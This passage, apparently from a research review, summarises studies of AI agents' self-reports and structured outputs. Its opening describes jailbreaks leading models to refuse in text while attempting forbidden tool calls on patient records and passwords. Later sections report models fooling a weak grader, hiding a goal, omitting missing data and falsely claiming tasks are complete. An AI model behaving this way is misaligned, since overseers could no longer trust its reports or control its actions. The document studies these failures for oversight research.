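An agent can also refuse a request in its text while making the forbidden tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to simulated tools for sensitive data, such as patient records and passwords, and asked them for data they were not supposed to retrieve. Most requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls and search patterns to identify refusals in the final text. They counted a refusal only if the text revealed none of the personal data.

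The researchers tested three versions of the developer's standing instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to verify that each action was authorized, and one told it to call tools proactively. With the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the instructions to verify authorization, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 both refused and attempted a forbidden call in 28% of all its runs with the instructions that encouraged tool use, 21% with the neutral instructions and 7% with the instructions to verify authorization.

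GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in its text, and in 84% of all runs under the same instructions. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal about whether GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call. Claude attempted one in 7% of the runs where it refused and 26% of all runs, so its refusals were informative.

Many of these cases are not clear contradictions. Tool calls come before the final text, so a model may fetch the records, recognize that it shouldn't share them, and refuse. The model would then be telling the truth if it said it can't share the records, but not if it said it hadn't accessed them. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls, but the researchers still counted the attempts. A model that tried a call, was blocked and told the user it couldn't help would therefore count as both refusing and acting, even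 though its text was accurate. The attempt is still a safety problem, because the query would have gone through without the block. False alarms explain little of GPT-5.2's result, because on legitimate requests the rules wrongly flagged at most 4.5% of runs for every model except DeepSeek (14.2%).

A follow-up paper, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested five open models with a different design. Each harmful request was written once as an ordinary chat message and again for a model with tools, and the two versions were run separately. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. The tool version led to an unsafe call for 10% of the requests that Command R 7B had refused in chat, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety lowered the rate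 in every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

These figures show that a refusal in chat is a poor guide to what the model will do with tools. They don't show a model refusing and acting in the same response, because the refusal and the call come from separate runs. The tool versions also named specific tools, so both the wording and the setting changed. Command R's rate is low partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

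Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In each one, they found a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The weaker the pattern was, the more likely the model was to make an unsafe call. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in the chat version prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. When the models still called a tool, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

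## Forms that a model fills in about its own work

Code can log an agent's tool calls, but it can't log whether the agent noticed a missing result or how much each factor counted in a decision. To record these, a developer can have the model fill in a form about its own work, with a named slot for each point, though the model still chooses every value. If models report more accurately in forms than in prose, structure would help even when no code generates the record.

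### A direct question and an open report

Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from Huang and colleagues (2026), who tested whether agents' reports hide flaws in the work. In one scenario, an agent queries a data tool, then sends a broader query that the tool accepts but never answers. The user then asks a question that only the broader query could settle, so the agent should reply that the data is still missing. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) states that GPT-5.5 disclosed the missing data in none of 200 reports. Yet when Huang and colleagues asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it identified the gap in 100% of the logs.

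The model could find the gap in such logs when asked, so ignorance can't explain this difference. The model can choose what to mention in an open report, but it has to address a specific point when asked about it directly.

The two figures slightly exaggerate the contrast. The 0% counts only reports that declined to answer from the old data. Another 41% mentioned the missing results but answered from the old data anyway, and the remaining 59% omitted the gap entirely. The direct question also specified what to look for. When Rocchia put the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it answered yes for all 110 logs, but every log had a gap, so a model that always answers yes would have scored just as well.

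A developer can write such a question only for a problem they have foreseen. For this problem they wouldn't need to ask the model, since code can search the log for a query without a result.

### A slot for whatever is unresolved

In October 2026, Rocchia tested a more general form, which is for reporting anything unresolved and doesn't name the problem. The study was preregistered: Rocchia published the methods and main tests before collecting the results. It used 100 artificial logs with a missing result and 100 matched clean logs in which the query returned. Rocchia included the clean logs to detect a model that reports gaps everywhere.

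GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer the user's question and then add a JSON record that followed one of two schemas. The short schema contained only a list of findings. The long one, from a code-review tool that Rocchia developed, also had fields for the status of each finding and the evidence for it. It ended with a section where the model had to list any open items or declare that there were none.

A judge model found that the record mentioned the missing result in 29 of the 100 logs with the long schema and in 5 with the short one. It found no such mention for the clean logs. In 24 logs only the long record mentioned the gap, and there were no logs where only the short record did. This split is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00000012), and a second run on the same logs gave 30 and 6. The long schema therefore made a difference, but it is nine times the length of the short one, so its section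 on open items may not be the reason.

In 71 of the 100 logs with a gap, however, the model declared that nothing was open. It made the same declaration in 99 of the 100 clean logs, so the declaration carries very little information. If half of all logs have a gap, the chance of a gap after the model declares that nothing is open is

0.71 / (0.71 + 0.99) ≈ 0.42

which is hardly better than the 50% before reading it. A form can rule out silence, but here the model mostly filled the slot with a false statement. Every record was valid under its schema, and 69 of the 71 false declarations also passed the code-review tool's own checks. Rocchia advises developers to check such declarations against the log or to label them as the model's own claim.

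The second run also graded the answers and added two prompts, the log alone and the log followed by "Be honest in your response."

| Added to the log | Answer omits the gap | Answer mentions it but uses the old data | Answer says the data is missing | Record states the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 25 | 2 | no record |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 | no record |
| Short schema | 78 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
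| Long schema | 70 | 26 | 4 | 30 |

With the long schema, all 30 records that stated the gap came with answers that also mentioned it. None of the 70 answers that omitted the gap had a record that stated it, so a reader of the answers would have learned nothing more about the gap from the records. With the short schema, 22 answers mentioned the gap but only 6 records did, so the prose was the better source. A form can lose information that the text contains if it has no suitable field for it.

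Rocchia's main test of the answers compared the honesty prompt with the long schema, counting only answers that said the data was missing. The two differed in four logs, all in favor of the honesty prompt, which could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The judge also failed a check fixed in advance, which required it to agree with a human in at least 80% of sampled cases in each category. The human accepted only 11 of 15 answers that the judge had put in the missing-data category, and only one of the four that decided the comparison. Rocchia therefore draws no conclusion about whether there was an effect on the answers.

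The failed check concerns the distinction between mentioning the gap and declining to answer. The human and the judge agreed in 46 of 48 cases on whether an answer mentioned the gap at all, so the drop in omissions from 73 to 9 is probably real, although it was not one of the planned tests. In this scenario, one sentence about honesty seems to have improved the answer far more than a schema of over 8,000 characters did.

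The records may have matched the answers so closely because the model copied each record from the answer it had just written, or because some logs made the gap easier to notice, which would improve both the record and the answer. The long schema may also have changed both, because the model saw it before writing anything. In 13 of the 24 logs where only the long record stated the gap, the answer written with the short schema had omitted it. Claude Opus graded both the records and the answers, so the two sets of grades may share errors. A developer could test for copying by requesting the form in a separate call that doesn't include the answer.

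The study covers one model at a low reasoning setting and one kind of gap, and the only human grader was the tool's developer. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a model reports more accurately in a form than in prose.

### Rewarding an honest report

GPT-5.6 Sol had no special training for Rocchia's form. OpenAI has tried training a model to report on itself, using a method called confessions (Joglekar et al., 2025). After the model finishes its main answer, it is asked for a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions. A judge model scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. A model that admits failure in an ordinary final report may lose its reward.

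Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations where it sometimes misbehaved, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. They counted how often the confession mentioned the specific misbehavior. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes the share of missed cases as low. But the model had already confessed well before the training, and the training improved its confessions only modestly.

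In another experiment, the model had to write lines with a set number of words and learned to fool a weak grader about the count. The grader caught about half of the wrong answers at first and fewer as training went on, but the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually about 100%. It is encouraging that the confessions improved while the main answers became more deceptive. Joglekar and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it's unclear how much of the rise that training caused.

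Both before and after training, confessions seemed to fail because the model was confused, not because it was hiding something. The training may therefore have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. It also can't make the model confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a related method in a setting where the model did face pressure to lie. The researchers trained a model on 770 examples, which included admissions of factual errors, then gave it a hidden goal in its instructions and questioned it. The model almost always revealed the goal, even when it was instructed to hide it and given a false goal to offer instead. Without the training, it almost never revealed the goal. However, the goal was written in the prompt, so the model could disclose it without working out anything about its own computation.

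Both methods change the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so the training could make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on, which the software switches off while the model writes its main answer.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found a good reason to reward a model's reports separately from its solutions. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that had learned from examples to admit failed attempts at a number puzzle. They then trained it further in 20 separate runs with different random seeds, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model and differed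 only in later random sampling, yet the final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. A developer who measures only accuracy would miss these differences.

The instability extended beyond admissions of failure. Feng and colleagues also taught the model to write "Thanks for the question." in some of its answers. The phrase's frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined where it belonged. When a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A schema with a required field is a rule of this kind, so it may make the model include a report more consistently. But a polite phrase can't be false, so the experiment doesn't show that a rule would make a report's content more accurate.

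In the main version of the puzzle, the model usually admitted failure in a new paragraph after its attempted solution. Inserting that paragraph break made admissions more frequent and more consistent between runs. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent still. At least in this small model, the paragraph break mattered more than evidence of failure.

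### Progress in one of four stages

Software also relies on models' reports while work is in progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 use a signal from the model to decide whether to continue or stop. They then used a form with a single field to test how accurate such signals are.

The agents had to solve simulated customers' problems with phone service. They had to end every message to the customer with a tag naming one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Software worked out the correct stage by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated system. Of eleven models that ran the full test, four almost always left the tag out. The other seven nearly always included it, but its accuracy depended heavily on the stage, as the results for four generations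 of GPT models show.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct when partly done | Correct when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The first column overstates the models' accuracy, because the software couldn't tell the first two stages apart and accepted either tag. In the middle of a task, the older models mostly named a stage they had already left. GPT-6 Astra got this stage right every time but often failed to report that a task was finished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate in the middle (95% and 74%) than at the end (64% for both).

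Some of the errors at the end may come from different definitions of "completed". In some tasks, the agent only had to transfer the customer to a human, and the software then counted the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion after such a transfer, perhaps because the customer still had the problem. In the other tasks, it never reported completion before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. A developer might well prefer this caution, but would have to specify it in the field's definition.

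GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, so the original parser found no valid tag in any of them and scored the model at 0% for every stage. For the last two models, the table gives the results after the researchers removed the wrapper.

Wang and colleagues also gave nine models the same scripted conversations and asked for either the four-stage tag or a fixed sentence that said whether the task was complete or still in progress. The tag was correct in 57.4% of the places where a report was due, and the sentence in 43.7%. Every model did better with the tag, even though the tag had four possible values and the sentence only two.

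This looks like direct evidence that structure helps, but the grading may account for much of it. Under a rule that required the exact form, the sentence scored only 29.1%, and 46% of the failures were paraphrases. If all the paraphrases gave the right status, counting them as correct would raise the score to

0.291 + 0.46 × 0.709 ≈ 0.62

which is higher than the tag's score. The relaxed rule behind the 43.7% still searched for the words of the correct sentence, so it probably rejected many paraphrases. For a program that reads the report, a paraphrase is a real failure. For a person, it's as good as the original.

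Most of the other failures in the scripted conversations were missing reports, or tool calls when the model should have reported. Wrong values were much rarer. Wang and colleagues therefore tried asking about the stage in a separate question. When asked after a reply that had left out the tag, the models gave the correct stage 98% of the time. But the correct stage was "gathering information" in every case, so a model that always gave that answer would have been right every time.

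In 820 cases, an agent had reported completion with a step still to do. When asked the separate question, the models repeated the error every time. Even with the earlier tag removed from the conversation, no model gave the right stage in more than 0.6% of its answers. A narrow question can bring out something a model left unsaid, as in the study by Huang and colleagues, but in these cases it almost never corrected a wrong judgment.

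A model's report can also change when the state of the task doesn't. The researchers took away the tool that an agent needed for the last step and told the agent that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves.

Such reports affect the work when software acts on them. In a further test, one version of the software ended the session whenever a required tag was missing or read "completed". Agents finished 40.8% of the tasks with this version, compared with 53.8% when the software required no tags and ended the session once the agent stopped making tool calls. In the first version, missing tags ended 22.7% of the sessions and false claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two versions also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.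 Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against the actual state of the task wherever the software can observe it.

### Reasons given as numbers

A form can also include fields for reasons, such as how heavily each factor counted in a decision. A number is easy to compare with a measurement, but researchers need to know the true weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made sure they knew the true weights by training new preferences into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

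They made up 100 characters, each of whom had one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of one attribute on a common scale. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

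The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation, or from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

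Plunkett and colleagues also tested whether training could improve the reports by showing the models the correct weights for half of the characters and testing them on the other half. Finally, they tried 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, so the models' choices reflected their existing assumptions about what such a character would want.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
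|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models with the trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in the actual ones, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

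Because the weights were random, this is good evidence that a model can report something true about how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues leave open how it does so. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, without giving it any ability to examine its own computation. The results for the new characters are weaker evidence, because a model could guess many of those weights from what people usually want. The researchers also did not ask the model for the same reasons in prose, so the study doesn't show that numbers are more accurate than words.

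*Strangers to Themselves*, by contrast, found almost no self-knowledge when models predicted rates, such as how often they would give in to a user who objects to a correct answer. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well (0.28). From a description alone, the models also predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

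Training a model on its own record helped it describe the behavior in that record, but also changed that behavior, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

One study asked models to report a weight, which affects every choice, and the other asked for a rate, which only emerges over many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that training can give a model access to something it computes while answering one prompt, but that the model never computes its rate of giving in to users at any one moment. This would fit Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have an advantage over outsiders only on single decisions. The preferences in the condo study were also newly trained and unusually clear-cut, which may have made them easier to report than most of what drives a model's decisions.

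*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reported reasons for financial predictions with measured ones. Four small open models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's license would lapse. The researchers measured each input's effect with SHAP, which replaces inputs with typical values and averages the changes in the estimate. They called an effect positive if higher values of the input tended to raise the estimate, negative if they tended to lower it, and neutral if there was little correlation. Each model also had to fill in a field for each input with "positive", "neutral" or "negative".

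The field matched the measured effect in 69 of 188 cases (37%), compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three values at random. When the form also asked for a short explanation, matches rose to 78 (41%), a gain so small that it may be due to chance. With the explanation, the best model, Gemma 2 9B, matched in 27 of 47 cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B matched in only 14.

These results are poor, but they are not a clean test of self-knowledge. The prompt asked what effect an input would have on the task, not what effect it had on the model's own estimate, so a model could answer correctly about bankruptcy in general and still not match its own attributions. "Positive" is also a confusing label when the outcome is bankruptcy, since a model might use it for inputs that are good for the company. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "profit" and "liabilities" in the input names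 influenced the answers, and they suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. The models were also weak at the tasks themselves, and some distinguished the two outcomes little better than chance.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of loans, looked closely at two inputs and found better agreement. Three models correctly reported the direction of the effect of the lender's credit grade. All three also reported that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, which matched the attributions for two of them. For Gemma 2 9B, however, high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. A lender that copied Gemma's answer into a rejection letter could blame a debt ratio that had counted in the applicant's favor.

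## When the reasoning is right and the recorded answer is wrong

A model can also work out the right answer in its text and then record a wrong one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked open models to join the last letters of four names. Given Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but wrote "aaday" instead of "aady" in the answer field. A program that stores only that field loses the correct working.

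### What a required format can cost

Research on whether formats themselves cause errors goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models often did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. In classification, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a set of medical diagnosis cases with JSON output switched on, perhaps because a restricted list of answers leaves less room for error. When models answered in ordinary prose and a second step converted the answer to the required format, most scored about the same as with prose alone.

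*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they must answer in a required format instead of free text. It tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with answers requested in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the prompt only asked for the format, and by 2.3 to 8.7 points when constrained decoding also enforced it. Of the four closed models, the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points from the request alone, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1 to 3 points.

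GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON even under constrained decoding, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. It began filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which produced valid records that contained no answer.

Open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. Having the model answer in free text and using a second call to format the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Having the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its formatted reply improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. The schema for the mathematics problems already had a reasoning field before the answer field, so that order alone had not been enough to prevent the loss.

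Another large loss occurred in an experiment that left almost no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 100 hard mathematics problems under four conditions.

| How the model had to answer | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with a long list of required parts | 34% | 852 |
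| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A forced function call is a setting that obliges the model to reply with a tool call, here one that submits the answer. In practice the model wrote only the arguments of the call, so it had to squeeze any working into them. When Fan let the model choose whether to use the tool, it did so on only 8 problems and got 57% right overall. The larger GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote out its reasoning and made the call in 70 of 100 replies, and lost no accuracy. The 10% therefore says little about JSON as a notation. It shows what happens when a developer takes the answer from a tool call and the model has nowhere to work it out. (The 9-point drop with plain JSON could be chance.)

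### The request, the grammar or the model

Researchers disagree about what causes these losses. In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured-generation company .txt, Kurt disputed the original finding soon after it appeared. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* and found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

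Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in scores mainly to the prompt's request for a format. Among their open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it even when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with 200 school mathematics problems.

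| Model | Free text | Prompt asks for JSON | Software enforces JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here asking for JSON did little harm or even helped, while enforcing it cost Llama a quarter of its answers. (An earlier run had put Qwen3-8B at only 27.2% in free text, because many replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer.)

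Fan attributes this to models near their limits being unable to reason and fill in a complicated form at the same time. To rule out the effect of longer instructions, Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for the same parts as the JSON schema, but in prose. On the hardest problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 88.7% right with a simple prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% throughout. Opus 4.7, a stronger model, still lost 5.3 points on competition problems, or 7 answers out of 133.

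"Capacity" is hard to determine, though. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free text, so nobody could have predicted from those scores that Haiku would lose 36 points and Sonnet none. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because its long JSON replies ran into the token limit. That may be why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model in mathematics, where the schema had only two fields. The limit doesn't explain every loss, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and no reply hit the limit.

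Nguyen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that most comparisons change the prompt or the expected output along with the decoding. They show that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, constrained decoding can't make the right answer less likely, as long as the schema permits it:

P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer, unconstrained) / Z

Z is the probability the model gives to permitted tokens, multiplied over every step on the way to the right answer. It is never more than 1. Suppose the shop's model gives "deny" a probability of 0.45, "approve" 0.15, and other words, such as "unfortunately", the remaining 0.40. Blocking the other words raises "deny" to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. It also raises "approve" to 0.25, so if the wrong decision was the more probable one before blocking, it still is afterward.

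In tests on ten open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics because hardly any of its unconstrained replies counted as valid JSON, and the researchers marked invalid replies wrong even if they contained the right answer. One common fault was wrapping good JSON in a Markdown code fence, which many products would strip. Lee and colleagues instead looked for the answer in replies that didn't parse, so they measured whether the model had found the answer rather than whether software could use the reply.

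Constraining the value itself corrected some wrong answers. When the schema required exactly four letters, the model that had written "aaday" recorded "aady", which is right. With such a constraint, Llama 3 8B's score on this task rose from 53.6% to 71.0% when it reasoned in free text before filling in the field. But when it had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored 2.0%, even with the same constraint on the answer. Where the reasoning took place made little difference for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 93.3% inside JSON and 95.7% outside.

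These results are easier to reconcile if the main question is how the format affects the reasoning. The proof holds the reasoning fixed. A grammar applied from the first token also constrains the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the effect can then go either way. A model that is only asked for JSON can still write out its working before the JSON, as some of their models did. A strict grammar prevents this, which may explain Llama's result in Verma's test. It would also explain why the two-step method works so well, whichever cause one favors.

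### Valid fields with wrong values

A valid field may hold the wrong value even when the required format doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a checked answer. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of 5,000 text records but got only 82.5% of the values right. The best model got 83.0% right. The best score was 67.2% on text taken from scanned documents and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

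In one meeting, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35", an error no schema would reject. Having the provider enforce the schema didn't help much. In a test of three models on the meeting transcripts, it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

Even the best model had 17% of its values marked wrong, but its rate of factual errors is probably lower. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" is marked wrong if the answer key has "American", and a correct list in a different order can score zero. Some schemas also include a free-text field. For example, one asks whether two film directors had the same nationality, and its six values are two names, two nationalities, a yes or no, and a sentence of reasoning. A model that got every fact right but worded the sentence differently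 would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. With partial credit for shared words, the best score on text rises to 88.7%.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) has a cleaner example because software could check each field against the request. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the prompt asked for JSON and when constrained decoding enforced the same schema, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with constrained decoding. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries under constrained decoding, the duration was the only wrong field. For example, one user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, and the entry had the right day, time, person and topic but lasted 180 minutes.

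Because the error is so specific, it looks more like a bad interaction between one model, one grammar and one field than a general loss of ability. The 43.5-point drop is therefore a poor guide to other systems. But a dashboard that counts valid entries would have shown 100% in both cases, hiding the drop.

The same problem affects tool choice. In Verma's tests on a public benchmark of function calls, all of Llama-3.1-8B's calls were valid and 55.5% were correct, with or without an enforced schema. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral-7B still called one 54% of the time.

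### Right facts, wrong decision

In the cases so far, the recorded value was wrong because of the format or a factual error by the model. A decision can also fail to follow from facts the model stated correctly. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, where the right decision can be calculated from the facts.

Suppose a player has to pay 10 chips to stay in a hand and the pot holds 50. The pot odds are

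10 / (50 + 10) = 16.7%

and on average it pays to stay in if the player's equity, roughly the chance of winning, is higher than that. Wang's prompt made the models write down their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 5 points, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in without raising the bet.

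In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule was to raise with any equity above 21.7%. The model copied out the rule but decided to call, saying a raise was "not justified" with a hand of marginal strength against several opponents. Wang found that Haiku had misapplied the rule in this way in 33.4% of its 653 wrong decisions that could be traced to a cause, compared with 8.4% of 466 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These errors made up 11.3% and 3.1%, respectively, of each model's decisions with complete answers. Most of the other errors came from poor equity estimates or borderline decisions.

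Of Haiku's misapplications of the rule, 99.5% erred on the side of caution, so they weren't random arithmetic slips. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% in a separate run. The model could evidently compare two numbers, but a vague impression of the hand often overrode the result.

The call may still have been a reasonable poker decision, since the rule is a simplification and caution can make sense against several opponents. The prompt also told Haiku to write the rule in those exact words, so the call could be read as a reasoned disagreement with a rule the model didn't choose. But if a shop has a written returns policy, a model that records "41 days" and "limit 30 days" and then approves the refund as a kindness has made an error, even if it explains why.

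Haiku's actions in the game, by contrast, almost always matched its stated decisions. When Wang had the model put its decision on a labeled line, the two differed in 0.7% of cases. When a program tried to find the decision in the free text instead, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4%, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied the step from facts to decision on a larger scale. They tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 fast systems, most of them decision models, which pick from a list of options and write no text. The systems chose an agent's next action in 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. They also separately answered factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For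 the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

Reading the situation correctly does help. The commercial decision model JEV chose a wrong action in 21% of the situations where it answered all the factual questions correctly, and in 38% of the others. Most of its errors still fell in the first group because that group made up 83% of situations. Some good actions were also missing from the answer key. When the researchers calculated the consequences in three simulators, between 5% and 42% of a fast system's supposed errors turned out to be optimal moves.

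A wrong action after correct answers could also mean the questions left out something important. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations with an ordered list of four rules, where the facts asked about were enough to determine the right action. JEV and an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly.

| How the action was chosen | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B |
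|---|---|---|
| By the model, from the history of events | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| By the model, from the history plus its own factual answers | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| By the model, from the correct facts alone | 100% | 99.4% |
| By code, from the model's own factual answers | 99.6% | 98.7% |

The models could find the facts and apply the rules, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. In half of its errors, JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the rest, it acted on a true fact that none of the rules mentioned. Another decision model, Clef, was right only 74.7% of the time with a nearly perfect list of its own answers in the prompt, while code that applied the rules to those same answers was right every time.

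GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 92.8% of these situations. Most of its errors came instead from misread facts, so seeing its own answers again didn't help. The remedy also depends on explicit rules. In a sample of the original situations, even giving systems the correct answers to the factual questions improved most of them by only 3 to 7 points. In the household simulator, JEV mostly knew the current state but not what to do next, so it gained 16 points when the researchers gave it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, but only about 5 from any list of facts.

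### One call or two

When a decision takes some working out, developers should let the model reason before it fills in the decision field. In Fan's experiment, a forced tool call with no room for reasoning performed by far the worst. Putting a "reason" field before the decision is better, but Lee and colleagues found that this may not be enough for weaker models.

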